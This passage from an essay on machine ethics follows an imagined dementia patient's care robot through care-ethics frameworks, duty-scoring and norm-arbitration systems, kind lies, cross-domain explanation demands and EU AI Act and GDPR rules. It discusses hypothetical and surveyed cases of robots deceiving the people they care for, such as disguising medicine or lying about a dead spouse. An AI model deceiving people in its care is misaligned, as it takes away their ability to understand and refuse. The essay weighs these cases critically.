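Care ethics judges care by the relationship between the people involved and by how well the carer notices and answers a need. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, applied it to robots, drawing on the political theorist Joan Tronto. According to *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, Tronto divides care into four connected stages, each with its own value. For Edith's tablet, they might look like this:

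| Stage | Value | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Noticing that Edith has pushed the tablet away and seems upset |
| Caring for | Responsibility | Taking on the task of doing something about it |
| Care-giving | Competence | Knowing what a missed dose does and how to offer the tablet again |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Finding out how Edith takes this, and adjusting |

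The last stage makes an account part of the care. On this view, the robot's job doesn't end when it delivers the tablet, because Edith's response shows whether the care was any good. The robot therefore owes her something closer to a conversation than a report. If she doesn't know why it keeps bringing tablets, she may feel nagged. If it tells her what the tablet is for and asks why she doesn't want it, she may say the last one made her dizzy, which her doctor needs to know.

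*Care ethics and the transformation of care* doubts that a robot can be attentive in Tronto's sense, which includes taking another person's need as a moral claim on oneself, because robots only register signals. Paro, a robotic seal, can calm agitated people with dementia, but it gives the same comfort whoever they are and whatever is troubling them. Edith's robot can therefore faithfully tell her "You seem upset", which reports something it detected, but not "I was worried about you". *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, by Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, argues for leaving some care activities to people and giving robots mainly those with a definite goal. Fetching a tablet is one of these, but reassuring a frightened woman who doesn't want to take it is probably a job for her daughter or a nurse.

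Attentiveness also gives the robot no guidance if Edith understands the risk and still says no. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, criticise van Wynsberghe's approach for its lack of principles and propose adding two, autonomy and vulnerability. There is little evidence about how robots designed in van Wynsberghe's way would behave. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, the framework is widely acclaimed, but no known empirical study has followed its method.

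### The refused dose

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson have worked on Edith's situation for years. AZoRobotics describes an early version of their system, which ran on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and weighed the risk of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version implemented in both a simulated robot and a real one.

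*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a care robot decides what to do. The robot has seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, respect autonomy, avoid long periods without interaction and prevent persistent immobility. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 (violates it a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot). A decision tree, which a program built from an ethicist's examples, assigns the scores based on what the robot perceives.

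The table shows the scores when the robot's battery is full and the patient has refused her medicine after a reminder. It omits the last two duties, which score 0 throughout.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Go back and wait for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
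| Charge its battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage her in some activity | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind her again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares the actions in pairs instead of adding up their scores. It uses a principle that another program learned from cases in which ethicists agreed which of two actions was better. That program started with very loose conditions for calling one action better than another, then tightened them until they fitted every case in which the ethicists preferred the first action and none in which they preferred the second. The resulting principle has ten clauses, and an action beats another if it meets all the conditions of at least one clause.

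Two clauses are enough to decide what the robot should do about the refused dose. Under the first, an action is preferable if it is at least as good as the alternative on every duty, except that it may be one point worse on readiness. Warning is therefore preferable to notifying, because the two differ only on autonomy, which warning harms less. Under the second, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better than the alternative on avoiding harm, no more than one point worse on commitments, no more than two points worse on doing good, and no worse on preventing immobility. Warning is preferable to waiting under this clause, although it is two points worse on doing good, the most the clause allows. The robot therefore warns Edith that it will contact her daughter, who is its overseer. If Edith ignores the warning, the robot's next step is to notify her daughter.

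The harm clause sets no limit on how much autonomy can be given up to avoid harm. An action that is one point better on avoiding harm can beat one that is four points better on autonomy, the largest difference possible. Autonomy decides between equally harmful options, so Edith gets a warning first, but her wish to refuse can never outweigh even a small harm by itself. The robot also gets no credit for accepting her refusal, because going away scores 0 on autonomy. Ethicists might defend this priority for someone with dementia and a weak heart, but it would be much harder to defend to a clear-headed adult who had decided to accept the risk.

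### From scores to an argument

The Andersons' robot could make this decision but not explain it. Liao, Anderson and Anderson added an explanation by using formal argumentation, a method that represents reasons as arguments that attack one another. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat everything that does. For the refused dose, the method works as follows:

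1. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour. Warning, notifying, waiting and charging qualify, while engaging and reminding satisfy no duty and drop out.
2. Each comparison that an action wins becomes an argument against the loser. For instance, the harm clause and the scores for warning together make an argument against charging.
3. The program works out which arguments stand. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it stands, and the arguments for the other three actions fall.

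If someone asks why the robot warned Edith, it can answer that avoiding harm outweighed some loss of good and of autonomy. If they ask why it didn't go and charge, it can answer that avoiding harm mattered more than staying ready, even with some loss of her autonomy. This second answer leaves out doing good because warning and charging score the same on it. Like the shopping robot's answers, these are faithful contrastive explanations. The robot could tell Edith more simply, "Missing this tablet could harm you. If you don't take it, I'll tell your daughter."

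The robot can also justify its assessment of the situation. In one example, it perceives that its battery is both low and fully charged, and that the battery is faulty. It rejects the "fully charged" reading and can explain why. It still warns the patient before recharging, unlike the robot imagined by Baum and colleagues, which leaves a dying patient to save its battery.

Edith might ask why harm should count for more than her wishes. The robot can cite the clause but not the cases behind it, because Liao and colleagues leave that link for future work. With the link, Edith's daughter could object that the ethicists had someone quite different in mind. A care ethicist would also complain that the robot can perceive ten things, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning", but not the reason for a refusal. If the tablets make Edith dizzy, the robot will explain its decision to her accurately,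 but that decision will have ignored the dizziness, which is the most important fact.

### When the family's norms conflict with the patient's

The Andersons' principle reflects the judgement of ethicists. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) instead proposes an adviser that takes norms from everyone with a stake in a machine's behaviour. Since the stakeholders can't be present for every decision, each has an "avatar", a stored set of their norms. The published examples involve smart homes and speakers, whose stakeholders are the household, the manufacturer and the law. In a care robot, the patient and the family would need separate avatars.

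A later version, which Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe, looks for a resolution at four levels. Suppose Edith has now refused two doses in a row and the avatars contain these invented norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Edith | If I refuse a tablet, keep it private. |
| Her daughter | If my mother refuses a tablet, tell me. |
| The manufacturer | Two refusals in a row count as a health risk. |
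| The law | If there is a health risk, a carer may tell a close relative. |

1. The adviser first considers each stakeholder separately. Edith's norm requires privacy and her daughter's requires telling, so there is a dilemma.
2. It then puts all their arguments together. Edith's argument and her daughter's attack each other with equal force. Either could stand, so the dilemma remains.
3. Next, it lets a single argument use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm turns two refusals into a health risk, and the law's norm then permits the robot to tell a relative. Permissions work as exceptions, so they defeat obligations. This one defeats Edith's argument and leaves her daughter's standing, and the adviser recommends telling the daughter.
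4. If a dilemma still remained, the adviser would use its own rules about whose norms take priority in which circumstances. After a single refusal, for example, it might put Edith before her daughter because there was no health risk, and the robot would keep the refusal private.

The robot could then tell Edith that her daughter had asked to be told about refusals, that the law allows this when there is a health risk, and that the manufacturer counts two refusals as a health risk. This is more useful to her than a priority number because it shows whose norm each step came from. She might accept the law but object to the manufacturer's definition, since a company that fears lawsuits has an incentive to call almost anything a health risk. Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders in sensitive applications could stop at the first level that resolves the dilemma, partly to avoid combining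 anyone's norms with a rival's judgements. That wouldn't help Edith, because the first two levels don't resolve her dilemma.

Liao and colleagues call the result a moral agreement, but the stakeholders may not agree with it. In the 2019 example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The parents' norms require the house to tell them and not the police, the manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires otherwise, and the law's norms require a call to the police. Two sets of arguments are acceptable, so the system chooses between them using a ranking of the values they serve, with legality at the top. Under one of the paper's two methods of comparison, the house calls the police. The family would get a clear explanation of a decision they had opposed. The ranking also needs a justification, and the researchers assume that someone, perhaps a certification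 authority, will supply one.

They also assume that stakeholders' values stay the same for as long as the system is in use, which is doubtful for someone with dementia. Edith may have asked for privacy two years ago but may now phone her daughter whenever she feels unsure. Somebody has to decide whether the avatar should represent her earlier values or her current ones.

Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that the adviser often works poorly when the consequences of an action are unclear, and that people often have to write the norms for such systems by hand. The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* project (2025–2028) is developing a version in which the avatars try to persuade one another and the machine explains the outcome in human terms.

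### Short accounts, late accounts and accounts to relatives

A complete account of the four levels would probably be useless to Edith. According to the computer scientist Tim Miller, whose work Liao and colleagues summarise, people expect an explanation to pick out one or two causes and take account of what they already know. "This is for your heart" may be enough for her, as long as the robot says more when she asks.

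*Ethics 4.0* (2023) offers some evidence about which reason a robot should give. It compared human and robot carers who either respected a patient's autonomy or decided for the patient's good. People found the carers who respected autonomy warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. They also found carers more trustworthy when the carers put the patient's good first and talked about the health gains, so naming the benefit of the tablet seems sensible. But a designer who aimed only for high trust ratings might build a robot that overrides patients' choices and cites health gains as the reason.

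Whether an explanation can wait depends on whether Edith could act on it. If she is upset, the robot could put the tablet aside and explain its purpose half an hour later, as long as the medicine allows the delay. But the robot has to give the warning about her daughter before the call, because Edith may decide to take the tablet to prevent it. Arnold and colleagues likewise want designers to consider when a robot gives an explanation and on what terms.

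When Edith can't follow a fuller account, the robot should give it to her daughter or doctor, including which doses Edith missed, what the robot told her and how she responded. Edith should still get an account of her own, because her understanding may come and go and her daughter's interests aren't identical to hers. A worried daughter may want to know everything, but Edith may feel spied on by a robot that reports everything. If the robot calls her daughter, it should tell Edith so in words she can follow.

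### Is a kind lie acceptable?

A robot that is allowed to leave things out, delay explaining and give the full account to someone else is close to deceiving the person it looks after. For example, a designer who wanted to keep the evenings quiet could program it to tell Edith that her heart tablet is a sweet.

By one test, a short account is honest if a longer one would not change her choice. If she would make the same choice about the tablet after hearing how it affects her heart rhythm, the robot can leave that out until she asks. It can't leave out the call to her daughter, for the reason already given.

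Some lies in dementia care are much easier to defend than the one about the sweet. Suppose Edith asks every evening when her husband will be home, though he died nine years ago. If the robot tells her he is dead, she may hear it as news, grieve, forget it and ask again the next day. Honesty normally helps people to run their own lives, but she can't remember this truth long enough to use it. If someone had asked her earlier, she might well have chosen to be spared. On this view, it is kind to tell her "He'll be back later", and insisting on the truth does more to ease the speaker's conscience than to help her.

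Opponents can answer that her memory is unreliable but not gone. In a lucid moment she may realise that the robot has been lying about her husband, and she would then have good reason to doubt what it tells her about the tablets. Lies also make life easier for carers, so a practice that begins with sparing her grief can spread to anything that keeps her quiet. And people can't object to a deception they don't know about. Carers often avoid the choice by responding to the feeling behind the question, such as by asking what her husband was like. That is honest and may be what she needs, but it fails if she keeps asking where he is.

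A robot changes this argument in two ways. A nurse can decide in the moment, whereas a manufacturer may set one policy for thousands of homes, so families and doctors need a justification they can examine beforehand. A robot can also record every false statement it makes. Edith's daughter and doctor could check this record to see if the lies were becoming more frequent or more convenient.

The purpose of a lie probably matters more than its wording. The lie about her husband is meant to comfort Edith and takes no decision away from her. Calling the heart tablet a sweet is meant to get past her refusal, and so is promising not to tell her daughter and then phoning the daughter. Both also misrepresent what the robot is doing, which denies Edith the explanation she would need to resist. If her doctor and family conclude that she can no longer make this decision and that missing the tablets would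 kill her, they should make it themselves, before the robot says anything false, and be ready to defend it.

Edith could settle part of this in advance. Early in her illness, someone could ask her what she would want to hear if she forgot that her husband had died, and whether she would ever want anyone to disguise her medicine. She may feel differently later, so her answers can't decide every case. But if a robot followed them and told Edith a comforting lie, it could justify the lie to her daughter by citing Edith's own wishes, a better reason than the manufacturer's default setting.

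## Do the demands differ between domains in kind or only in degree?

Edith's robot can justify a comforting lie by citing wishes she expressed years earlier. A driverless taxi has no such agreement with a child who runs in front of it, and an army has none with the people it fires at. Care, driving and war may make different demands, or they may make the same demand in circumstances that affect how fully anyone can meet it. Two demands differ in degree if one calls for more of the same thing, such as more detail or a faster answer. They differ in kind if a good answer to one would not answer the other at all.

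### One demand for every domain

One argument that the demand is the same across domains starts from responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine Herbert, who is hiring a manager with the help of software. He puts an applicant, April, in his top three because she has excellent grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language, but the software doesn't. It may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs.

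Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which. If he follows the software, he may be discriminating against April, and if he overrules it, he may be harming his company. Either way, he doesn't know what he is really doing, so nobody can properly hold him responsible for it. The software is useful to him mainly when it disagrees with him, which is when he needs its reasons. Baum and colleagues conclude that such systems should report the considerations that actually led to the recommendation, or at least the most relevant ones.

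Herbert could trust whichever of them has the better record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but point out that it is hard to tell who is better at choosing managers. It is much easier to tell who is better at reading eye scans, so the argument is stronger in hiring than in some parts of medicine.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on hiring. Herbert could be a doctor who disagrees with a treatment recommendation or an officer who doubts a target list. But the argument does require someone who is present and has time to think, and a driverless car has no such person in the last second before a crash. Baum and colleagues claim only that explanations with reasons are "often" the best way to keep someone responsible.

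Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead from the people affected by decisions. They need to be able to tell institutions what matters to them, adjust their behaviour to the rules and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. It matters most when people can't avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a court, an employer or a welfare office. For example, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to evaluate its teachers, and those who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

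The right Vredenburgh defends is fairly modest. An institution has to state the rule it applies, the main reasons for the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it, but it doesn't usually have to reveal what motivated a particular decision. One of Vredenburgh's examples is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year.

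Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. The program spreads her income evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without learning more about how the program had handled their own cases. Many people would need help to do this, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers.

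The interest behind the right to explanation is the same in every domain, but the duties differ in degree. In Vredenburgh's view, the right doesn't apply when the stakes are low. An institution that distributes serious harms or entitlements must not use a procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough if applicants are equally well placed to use it. US lenders, for example, must give their main reasons whenever they refuse credit, but US discrimination law makes employers justify their hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination.

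### The decision or the machine

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks a decision that could harm someone requires an explanation, whoever or whatever makes it, and that it is a mistake to demand explanations from a type of machine. Robbins's daughter owes a reason when she hits her brother, but "I don't know" is good enough when she suddenly starts dancing. Nobody concludes from the first case that children must be able to explain everything they do.

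This view explains why demands vary so much within each domain. A military aircraft's turn in a dogfight needs less explanation than an army's decision to treat a man beside a rocket launcher as a fighter. A driverless car's choice of parking space needs less explanation than its distance from a cyclist.

But it can be hard to tell which decisions are harmless. Robbins discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and detects an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins argues that it can't cause harm, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. This seems to overlook that an operator who would have recognised the arrest may relax when the software detects nothing, just as hospital clinicians made worse diagnoses when they saw a biased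 model's predictions.

Robbins also argues that people can judge a machine learning system's explanation only if they already know which considerations should count, and that if they know this, they can write an ordinary program instead. But people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each. A doctor knows that blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke and that a surname doesn't, but probably couldn't write down an accurate formula for the risk. The doctor could still spot a fault if the system's explanation cited the surname.

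### The person who receives the account

Robbins and Vredenburgh disagree about who should receive the explanation. If a bank's software rejects a loan application because the applicant's debt is high relative to her income, Robbins would direct the explanation mainly to the loan officer, because the officer knows whether that ratio justifies a refusal and the applicant probably doesn't. Vredenburgh would also give the applicant an explanation and have an expert help her use it.

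A loan officer and an applicant could both be right to want different explanations of the same decision, because the officer has to control the decision and the applicant has to decide whether to contest it or pay off some debt and reapply. This suggests that what a system must explain depends on who receives the explanation. On this view, a medical regulator has more in common with a vehicle regulator than with a patient. Both regulators need evidence about thousands of cases before they approve a system, while a patient or an injured pedestrian needs a plain account of one event.

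The view works well for regulators and investigators, but less well for the people a decision affects. The woman with cancer wants to choose her own treatment. The parents of the girl in Santa Monica may want to know whether the taxi was going too fast. If an army's drone kills a soldier, his parents may want to know whether he had tried to surrender. All of them are laypeople, but a good answer for one would be useless to the others.

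### Public norms and private life

One could also argue that machines can be morally competent only in limited areas of public morality. Communities can write down and enforce some moral requirements, such as those of traffic or fair hiring. As in the Kantian argument about driverless cars, a machine can meet these requirements without motives, and it can justify its actions by citing a norm that anyone can look up. Comforting a widow is different because it depends on knowing and caring about her. A machine could describe what it did for her, but it couldn't truthfully give the reason that makes such an act good.

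If this is right, the demands differ in kind, and machines should stay out of some areas because they can't give an acceptable account there. The objection that autonomous weapons can't kill for the right reasons suggests that these areas may include even some public decisions.

But the boundary doesn't follow the four domains. A hospital may have written rules for allocating beds, but telling a patient that she is dying takes tact that no rule captures. Edith's robot could justify its tablet reminders by citing a public norm about safety, even if it ought to leave her grief to her daughter. Public norms can also require judgement, as with the British legal standard that a car should match a "careful and competent" driver. So the view may be a good guide to which tasks to give a machine, but it doesn't show that care as a whole demands something that driving doesn't.

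### Is there a right to an explanation at all?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They argue that the most popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of securing what people want from explanations. They also object that its defenders demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

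Taylor argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023) that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead, much as London does for medicine.

An auditor could have found the Australian program's fault by comparing its estimates with people's real fortnightly pay, without explaining anything to them. The audit would also have helped those who never complained. But until someone does one, the fruit picker can't dispute her notice without knowing the method.

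Vredenburgh adds that evidence of a problem is often useless to people who lack expertise. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family.

The case for judging systems by their outcomes rather than their explanations is stronger in driving than in welfare. A cyclist can't appeal against a car's decision to pass close to her, and she would gain more from a regulator that checks passing distances across a million journeys than from an explanation afterwards. So even someone who denies a general right to explanation has reason to treat welfare and driving differently.

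People who work with an accurate machine can also get disappointing results. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with advice from software that was right 86 percent of the time. They kept their own answer in 72 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the software. Trusting the software more isn't always the solution, because in another experiment, with 181 recruiters, those who had the more accurate of two systems put in less effort and did worse overall.

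Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want explanations, but admits that current explanations typically fall short. Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision, not of the AI. A doctor could use an opaque program to find scans that deserve a second look, then justify the diagnosis from what the scan shows. This approach could also work for a planned air strike, if an analyst has time to check the target independently. It can't work for a driverless car that is about to hit someone, because no person makes the final decision.

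### What people want when the domain changes

Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries to compare the value of accuracy and explanation in several uses of AI. The juries ranked accuracy above explanation in health care, but not in hiring or criminal justice.

The jurors' reasons help explain this difference more than the stakes alone do, since a criminal court can affect someone's life as much as many illnesses can. Jurors who emphasised explanation thought it would help people learn and improve their prospects, and help others detect bias. A rejected applicant can gain a qualification and try again, but a stroke patient can do little with the reasons behind a diagnosis. Doctors can also often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, whereas an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

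If these features matter more than the domain, people should want more explanation in medical cases that share them. For example, a patient refused a liver transplant because of heavy drinking could act on the reason, and nobody will see how the transplant would have gone. If a jury still put accuracy first in this case, it would be treating medicine as special.

Nussberger and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of stakes more directly. People thought understanding an AI system was more important when its decisions had high stakes or distributed something scarce. But when they had to trade understanding against accuracy in those cases, they favoured accuracy. Higher stakes seem to make people want more of both, which is a difference in degree.

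A third study seems at first to show a difference between domains. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories about a robot that deceived someone, then asked how they would justify the deception.

| Setting | What the robot did | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave a common justification |
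|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care of an elderly woman | Lied to her about her dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% |
| Cleaning a rented home | Secretly recorded the guests | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% |
| Work in a shop | Acted as if lifting hurt it | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% |

Most of the common justifications for the lie were about preventing harm, and the rest were about sparing the woman's feelings. For the recording, people mentioned security or checking the quality of the robot's work, but 58 said nothing could justify it, compared with only 10 for the lie. People disagreed widely about the lie, which the average approval doesn't show, so the result doesn't settle what a robot should tell Edith.

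The study can't show that people are more tolerant of deception in care than in cleaning or retail, because each setting came with a different kind of deception. Who benefits from the deception seems to explain the results better. The lie was for the woman's own sake, while the recording served somebody else, and 111 of the 161 people who read about the recording named the home's owner or manager as another deceiver. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the deception, researchers could test each deception in each setting, using nine stories. For example, a care robot would secretly record the woman for her family, and a shop robot would tell a customer a kind lie.

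### What is left for the domain to explain

Time pressure largely determines when an account is useful. The health professionals in the simulated pandemic could hardly read explanations while they worked, whereas an officer who plans a strike a week ahead has time to study them. The stakes affect how thorough an account should be, and its audience affects how technical it can be. None of these factors depends on the domain, although some domains have more emergencies than others.

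The causal part of an account is much the same in every domain. Someone investigating a death in a hospital, on a road or in an air strike needs to know what the system detected, what else it could have done and why it chose as it did.

The reasons that can justify a decision differ in kind between domains, even when the stakes, the time pressure and the addressee are the same. Suppose a machine makes a decision in two seconds, a man dies as a result, and a week later his sister asks why. If he was a patient, the hospital might say that its last ventilator went to someone with a better chance of surviving. If he was an enemy soldier, the army might say that he was a lawful target and that killing him brought a military advantage. The army's reason could never excuse a hospital, and the hospital's reason is irrelevant to a drone strike.

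The demands seem to depend on the relationship between the people who use the machine and the person it affects, and the domain may be only a rough guide to that relationship. A hospital or a care robot is supposed to act for that person, a car has to share the road with them, and a weapon acts against them. If a soldier is wounded and captured, and an army's medical robot treats him, the robot's users owe him the reasons a doctor would give, even though he is in a war zone. The relationship would also help explain why people accepted a lie told for a woman's own sake more readily than a recording made for somebody else.

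Engineers should therefore be careful about reusing one system's justifications in another. They could probably reuse the software that records what a machine detected and considered. But a care robot that justified overriding Edith's wishes by citing the lowest total risk to everyone would be treating her the way a self-driving car treats strangers on the road.

### How far European law reaches

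European Union law gives people a right to an explanation in some of these situations but not in others, and the stakes alone don't determine which. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, an affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the organisation that used the system, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*.

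The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in a list called Annex III. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and migration. A separate list, Annex I, covers products such as medical devices and lifts, and Article 86 doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are on that list. This divides the four domains unevenly:

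| Domain | Covered by Article 86 | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Triage of emergency patients | Software that is high-risk only as a medical device |
| Driving | Nothing central to driving | Cars, which have their own safety laws, and safety systems for managing road traffic |
| War | Nothing | Systems for exclusively military purposes, which are outside the whole act |
| Care | Public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services | Most decisions by a robot in someone's home |

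If a public authority used software to cut Edith's hours of home help, she could probably demand an explanation under Article 86, but she couldn't demand one if her robot phoned her daughter. The woman with cancer probably couldn't demand one under Article 86 either, because her hospital's software is likely to count as a medical device.

The law seems to distinguish mainly between institutions that allocate things and products that might injure people. An institution must answer to the affected person after the decision, while a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator beforehand. This fits Vredenburgh's focus on institutions and the idea that what must be explained depends on who is owed the explanation. But someone injured by a product may also want an explanation, and Article 86 doesn't entitle them to one. The military exclusion has a different basis, which is that national security remains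 the responsibility of the member states.

The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, isn't limited to a list of uses. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them has significant effects and rests solely on automated processing of their personal data. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling means that an automated step can count as the decision if it plays a determining role in the final result. The rule might therefore still apply to a hospital where a doctor approves whatever the software recommends. Partly because of this ruling, AlgoSoc thinks Article 86 adds little.

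In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the court decided in February 2025 what such information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) says the ruling "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation whose existence scholars had disputed.

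In effect, the court asked for a faithful account, not a justification, and suggested that a contrastive account could be enough. A credit agency could comply by saying that a higher income would have changed the score, without defending the weight it gives to income. That would help someone who wants to qualify next time, but not someone who thinks the scoring rule is unfair.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed much of the EU's AI Act. The main duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article appears to apply already. But it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and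 a hospital could argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until those rules take effect.

The delay could also leave some systems outside the act for much longer. According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties start comes under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A private hospital that buys triage software in 2027 might therefore be able to use it for years without coming under the act.
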